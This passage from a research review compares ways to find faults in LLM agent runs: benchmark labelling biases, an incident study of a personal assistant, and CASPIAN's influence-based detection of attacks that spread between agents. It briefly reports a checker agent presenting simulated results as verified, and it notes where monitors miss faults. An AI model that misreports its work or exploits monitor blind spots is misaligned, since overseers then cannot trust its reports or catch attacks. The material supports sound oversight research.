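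An agent that omits a protection leaves faulty code to inspect, unlike one that gives up. But removing parts of the trace one at a time would not reveal a check that no agent made.

### Why naming the last step can be right 96% of the time

A benchmark needs a labelled step for every failure, including those without a decisive one. SILENT-Bench uses the point where the agent gave up, which is the hand-off to a person or the last tool call. That point is almost always at the end, so a rule that names the last step without reading anything does very well. In a separate set of runs, it compared with the activation method like this:

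| Runs | Always naming the last step | Most unusual activations |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 12% |
| Airline, Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 53% |
| Airline, Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 31% |

The rule's success comes from the labels. On 38 failures with a verified step, the best position-only rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random choice.

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting what position alone can achieve:

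positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each candidate rule always names the first, middle or last step. The researchers choose the best rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half, so the rule isn't tested on the data used to choose it. On the smaller model's airline runs, the activation method's lift is 53 − 88 = −35 percentage points. A negative lift shows that a method did worse than a rule that ignores the content, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the content too.

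The researchers applied the correction to 30 combinations of method and benchmark. Only six clearly beat the position rules, and all six were language models finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Some methods that the researchers couldn't rerun also beat the position rules, based on their published scores. On the shorter runs in Who&When, for example, RAFFLES's published score is 51.6%, while always naming the second step gets 26%. The second-step rule slightly beats the best result in the benchmark's original paper.

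As with Who&When, scores also depend on which step counts as decisive. A Mistral model judging the airline runs tended to pick an early cause and matched the label 41% of the time. It matched 85% of the time when the prompt explained that unfinished tasks were labeled at the point where the agent gave up. A developer who wants to prevent the failure would probably learn more from the early cause.

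### Failures in daily use

Somebody has to notice failures in daily use because there is no benchmark score to reveal them. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that the automatic checks had missed at first. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of them.

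In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error message was saved in a store of research notes. A language model mistook the error for news and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to its user. An influence ranking would probably have helped, because removing the error text should have changed the report completely, and anyone who then read that text would have seen the problem. An anomaly detector that examined the notes might also have flagged it.

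In another incident, a new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. It left no log, so neither method would have had a trace to analyze. A detector could catch this only by checking whether expected runs happened.

Wu also found that the automatic audits would not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance. For 13 of the 15, checks added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind. The study covers one system run by one person, who describes the 70% as a qualitative estimate, and it excludes by design anything that the tests caught immediately. The checks were mostly fixed rules, so the result provides little evidence about detectors that learn from normal runs.

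### Evidence that no agent used

Faults in multi-agent systems often occur long before anything looks wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault came before the step that human experts had labelled decisive, often because an early plan contained the wrong assumption.

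In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned the evidence but continued anyway. In one of these, a checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

Leave-one-out would score most of this evidence near zero and rank it at the bottom, because removing something that no agent used changes nothing. Yet the run might have succeeded if an agent had used it. To find such evidence, an analyst would have to make it more prominent, for example by repeating it just before the next decision, and see whether the outcome improves.

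Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully corrected it. Orchestrators often noticed that agents were stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but they didn't diagnose the cause and kept the belief that had led to the loop.

Claude made these annotations, and Wang and colleagues haven't measured how often people would agree with them. The starting points Claude marked were within one step of the human labels in 59% of the Who&When runs. A plain text search, which needed no such judgement, found another fault in the benchmark. In 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator.

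### The closest direct comparison

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, come closest to testing influence and anomaly detection on the same traces. Their system watches for attacks that spread from agent to agent. After every turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts:

influence of A on B = information shared by A's activity and B's behaviour, given B's history

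CASPIAN does this separately for messages, memory, tools and execution, and combines the results into one table of influence between agents. It summarises this table by its two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. It treats a change in these values as suspicious when their sum, the larger value, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger all increase.

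If the values rise from 2.0 and 0.5 to 3.0 and 1.5, their sum grows from 2.5 to 4.5, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. CASPIAN would start monitoring this run, but it raises an alarm only after further checks, such as whether the influence has spread to several channels or the pattern has lasted several turns.

The researchers used 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, and ran each in four multi-agent frameworks. These are results for one of the frameworks, AutoGen:

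| Method | AUROC | Attacks caught with 5% false alarms | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 0.942 | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| GUARDIAN, graph anomalies | 0.818 | 63.2% | 49.8% |
| BlindGuard, graph anomalies | 0.815 | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| Language model reading the full run | 0.811 | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| Perplexity, unusual wording | 0.578 | 13.2% | 7.6% |

CASPIAN caught over 20 percentage points more attacks than either graph detector in the table. Estimating influence seems important to this result. When Venkatesh and colleagues replaced the estimate with a simple similarity score, the AUROC across all their tests fell from 0.906 to 0.748. They report that the monitoring adds less than 1% to the running time.

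CASPIAN also ranks the agents after an alarm. In tests of this ranking on three frameworks, it identified the agent where the attack entered in 73% to 86% of cases. It was less reliable at identifying the agents that strengthened the attack and passed it on, and got all three right in only 33% to 51% of cases.

CASPIAN's results are good evidence that patterns of influence can reveal attacks that other detectors miss. But the influence is predicted, and nobody removed or replaced an agent's output to confirm it. If two agents read the same poisoned page and one reacts a turn later, the earlier one may appear to have influenced it. CASPIAN is also partly an anomaly detector, since it looks for sudden changes in how the agents affect each other. All the harms were deliberate attacks, so the results don't cover agents that give up.

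Cha and colleagues found by replay that unusual events tend to have smaller effects. This doesn't show that detectors miss harms, because the replays measured how much an event changed a run, not whether the change was harmful.

### The experiment that is still missing

There seems to be no published study that runs a trained anomaly detector and a ranking based on interventions on the same traces, then counts the harms that each one finds. The comparison suggested earlier for CausalArmor could be extended to other kinds of harm like this:

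1. Collect runs whose results software can check, such as changes to a database. Include harmful actions, unfinished tasks, hidden instructions and false records, along with successful runs that contain odd but harmless material.
2. Train the detector on other successful runs, and have it score every component of the test runs.
3. Replace each component with a neutral substitute, replay the rest of the run at least ten times, and rank the components by how much the outcome changes.
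4. Show a reviewer the top three components from each method, without saying which method chose them, and ask which are faulty.
5. Count the faults that only the ranking found, only the detector found, both found and neither found.

If, across 200 failures, the ranking found 30 faults that the detector missed and the detector found 15 that the ranking missed, the difference would be fairly convincing, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With eight components per run and 10 partial replays per component, the ranking would need 16,000 partial replays. A detector like the one in SILENT-Bench would score the same runs in under a second.

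The successful runs need a separate comparison that counts the time reviewers spend on harmless components, because a detector can find no anomalies but a ranking always has a top component. For the unfinished tasks, the researchers would also have to insert the missing action and replay the run, because replacing recorded components can't show what would have happened if the agent had taken that action.
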